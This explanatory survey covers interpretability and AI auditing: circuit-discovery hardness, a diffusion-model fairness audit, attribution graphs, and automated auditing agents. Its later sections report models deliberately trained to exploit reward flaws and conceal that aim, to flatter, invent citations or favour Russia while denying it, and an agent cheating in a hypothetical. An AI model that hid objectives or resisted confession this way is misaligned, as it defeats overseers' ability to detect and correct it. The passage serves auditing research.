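*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a better method could be both fast and certain for multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of every transformer. A method counts as fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. Many of the questions studied are NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also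 solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists have sought fast methods for decades without success. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u neurons or fewer reproduce the network's output by themselves? | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Would deleting some u neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | At least as hard |
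| Would patching some k neurons or fewer from another run produce that run's output? | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Fast | – |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't lose? | Fast | Unknown |

The first question is harder when it covers every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then requires ruling out failure on all of them. Limiting the question to shallow networks or small weights doesn't remove the difficulty. Accepting a nearly minimal circuit doesn't either, since no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

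### What worst-case hardness implies in practice

These theorems show that any fast method must fail on some networks, but a particular trained model might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing searches often return inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. The choice of prompts, measure and replacement values can also change a circuit, so that evidence is weaker than it looks.

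The theorems also require the circuit by itself to reproduce the output exactly, whereas an auditor may accept a recovery of 0.90. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing small errors in the output would make the problem easier.

Auditors can get around some of this hardness in practice. Software can translate the NP-complete questions into a standard logic problem, which solvers developed over decades often handle well. Auditors can also choose an easier question, such as the last one in the table. To answer it, they can delete neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The circuit just before the final deletion still produces the original output, but it can't do so without the last neuron deleted. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC succeeds when it does because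 it is well suited to this easier problem.

Auditors can also reduce the number of runs by testing only a shortlist of neurons. To check whether deleting any combination of 10 suspect neurons changes the output on one input, an auditor needs at most 1,024 runs, regardless of the network's size. An expert or a quick method such as attribution patching could supply the shortlist, but the result covers only the neurons on it.

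Khanzadeh and colleagues report a similar result about choosing experiments. Their method looks for an intervention for which the remaining candidate explanations predict different outcomes. Deciding whether one exists within a resource limit is NP-complete, even if every variable is true or false, has at most two direct causes and takes the same resources to change. The problem becomes tractable if the auditor limits how many variables an intervention can set. With 100 true-or-false variables and a limit of two, there are 20,000 interventions to check. With no limit there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, because each variable can be set to true, set to false or left alone. But a certificate based on the 20,000 doesn't cover interventions that set three or more variables.

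### Saving runs with a learned substitute

Even an audit that involves no search can take many runs. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examine whether an image generator draws mostly men or mostly women when the prompt mentions neither. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the estimates:

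noise = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The user chooses the guidance scale, w. A larger w makes the images follow the prompt more closely, but it can also change the proportion of men and women in them, so a generator that looks fair at one setting may not be fair at another.

Another model (CLIP) gives each finished image a "masculine" score between 0 and 1, and the auditor averages these scores for each setting. The fairness gap is the distance between that average and 0.5. The auditor reports the largest gap across all settings and compares it with a tolerance of 0.10.

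To avoid generating every image, Rahman and colleagues train a small causal model of the generator. They reduce each half-finished image to its masculine score, and a transformer learns how the score changes from step to step under each setting. The transformer can then predict a final score from a starting score without generating an image. One prediction takes 0.259 seconds, compared with 5.035 seconds for an image, a 19.4-fold speedup. People chose the causal model's variables, the known order of the steps fixed the direction of its arrows, and software learned the rest.

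The substitute's answers hold under three conditions:

- **The question is about the setting's effect on the final score.** Two half-finished images with the same score can develop differently, so the substitute may be wrong about what would happen if someone edited an image partway through.
- **The data determine the answer.** Whoever collects the data chooses w, so no hidden cause influences both w and the image. The data must also include the setting in question.
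- **The substitute has learned the data well.** If ε measures how far its predicted score paths diverge from the real ones, its average error in the probability of any range of final scores up to a threshold is at most √(ε/2). An ε of 0.02 would give an error of at most 0.1.

The experiments went beyond the second condition, because the training data covered the settings 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the tests used eight others, four of them between 10 and 20. The theorem doesn't cover those eight settings, so the evidence for them is a comparison with images from the real generator. Across three prompts and eight settings, the distance between the predicted and real distributions of scores ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. In 18 of the 24 cases, the distance was no larger than expected from resampling the real scores.

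That was accurate enough for clear verdicts on "lawyer" and "librarian". The estimated largest gap was 0.367 to 0.468 for "lawyer", where the images skewed male, and 0.405 to 0.506 for "librarian", where they skewed female, both above the tolerance. For "scientist" it was 0.068 to 0.168, which is inconclusive. These ranges allow for the limited number of samples but not for the substitute's errors. Errors as large as those in the comparison would not have reversed the verdicts on "lawyer" or "librarian", but they could easily change the verdict on a generator close to the tolerance.

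The substitute saves less computation than its speedup implies. For each prompt, Rahman and colleagues ran the generator 6,000 times to train and validate the substitute and 1,600 times to check it at new settings. The widths of the published ranges match an audit of eight settings with 1,000 samples each, so 8,000 ordinary runs would have been enough to do the audit without a substitute. A substitute becomes worthwhile when the auditor reuses it for many more samples. It also shifts computation from the auditor to the developer if, as the paper proposes, the developer supplies the original runs and the auditor only trains and checks the substitute.

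### The human work behind one explanation

Someone still has to interpret what a search inside the network finds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied Anthropic's attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even in those cases the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they are not typical.

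Even one of the simpler examples required manual work. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers labelled each feature after looking at texts that activate it, then grouped the features by hand under headings such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The resulting graph had a two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

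Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which prevented them from relabelling features to fit the results. But some of their other checks could not have failed. Their technique holds the activations before a chosen layer at set values, which guarantees that any effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph's direct arrows. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output.

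If a person took two hours to interpret each graph, the graphs for the 111 résumés in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study would take 222 hours and, at the same success rate, explain about 28 decisions. Tools such as circuit-tracer and HYVE may reduce this work, but someone still has to check whether the proposed explanation is right.

### From one prompt to a long agent run

An explanation of a model's behaviour on one prompt may not apply to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before it began the second line, and changing those features at that point changed the line's last word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the researchers' tools may have missed the features. They describe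 their cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

A circuit can also match the network on every prompt in a dataset but differ from it on other prompts. Adolfi and colleagues' results suggest that no fast general method can check a circuit on all possible inputs.

Long agent runs are harder to audit fully because an attribution graph typically explains the choice of one token (a word or part of a word), and a run can contain millions of tokens. The auditor has to pick the few steps that seem decisive, which already requires a judgement about what caused the behaviour.

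To test such a step, an auditor has to change it and run the agent again, but a long run is hard to repeat exactly. The model's output is partly random, websites and other programs may respond differently the second time, and a small early difference can lead the agent to act differently later. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents also reacted to one another. Without one agent's message, the others might have written different replies, and an auditor cannot tell from the records what those replies would have been.

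Often the best available test is to restart the agent many times from a saved point, with and without the change. Suppose the agent cheats in 60% of restarts that include a certain message and 15% of those that don't. The message then raises the chance of cheating from that point on by 45 percentage points, but the original agent might still have cheated without it. If the rates are exact, at most 15 of every 60 runs that cheat with the message would also have cheated without it, so the message made the difference in at least three quarters of them. Auditors can't tell from the records alone whether it made the difference in the original run.

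Even this requires a faithful copy of the agent's surroundings and the original model, which METR lacked for most of the agents in the attack.

### Automated auditors and planted behaviours

If people can't examine enough of a model's behaviour, AI agents might do it for them. Researchers test these agents on models in which they have planted a problem, so they know what the agents should find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier contest in which four human teams examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the teams found the objective.

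Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, but it often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used this contest to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to a new model. The training data and interpretability tools were both key to winning, and an outside auditor would usually have access to neither.

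Anthropic's other agents had narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

A single hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging an auditor. AuditBench has 56 models, which result from planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways each. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All of them then had further training not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of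 late 2026. It had no causal graph or proposed algorithm to start from, and made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Attempts that named the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many such prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with many such prompts | 51.6% |
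| Reading transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. Much of their advantage came from a second model that wrote the prompts. When the agent had the same techniques without that model's help, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

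Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, which also penalised confessions directly, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. In one favourable case, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to AI regulation, and the agent detected a model's bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. But two tools that needed no internal access found the same bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

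The training method mattered as much as the tool. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A developer that validated its auditor only on the easiest group could therefore be badly overconfident when auditing a real model.

### False leads

The success rates are a poor measure of how often these auditors are wrong. An attempt in AuditBench ends with ten guesses and counts as a success if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The other nine can be wrong without lowering the score, although a developer would have to investigate all ten. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a normal model. Some guesses that seem wrong may be correct, because Sheshadri and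 colleagues did not remove quirks that Llama already had.

Tools sometimes misled the auditing agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false confessions. Transcripts from Petri led it to test for motives such as self-preservation, which agents without the transcripts almost never suspected. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the model about a third as often. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but misread it. The summaries plainly described one model growing more peppy as a conversation went on, but the agent took this for an attempt to please the user.

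Planted behaviours let researchers measure such failures, but they may also make auditing look easier than it is, because the narrow training used to plant them can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. However, a more capable auditor might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same tools.

These contests also test only part of a causal audit, because an agent can win by naming the behaviour without finding what produces it inside the network. Much of what such agents contribute to real assessments is likewise evidence of behaviour, not of its cause. When Anthropic assessed Claude 4 before its release, the agent that held hundreds of conversations found several behaviours that the company then described in the system card, its public report on the model. One was a tendency to fall into a "spiritual bliss" state. The conversations are evidence that this tendency exists, but they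 don't establish what causes it.
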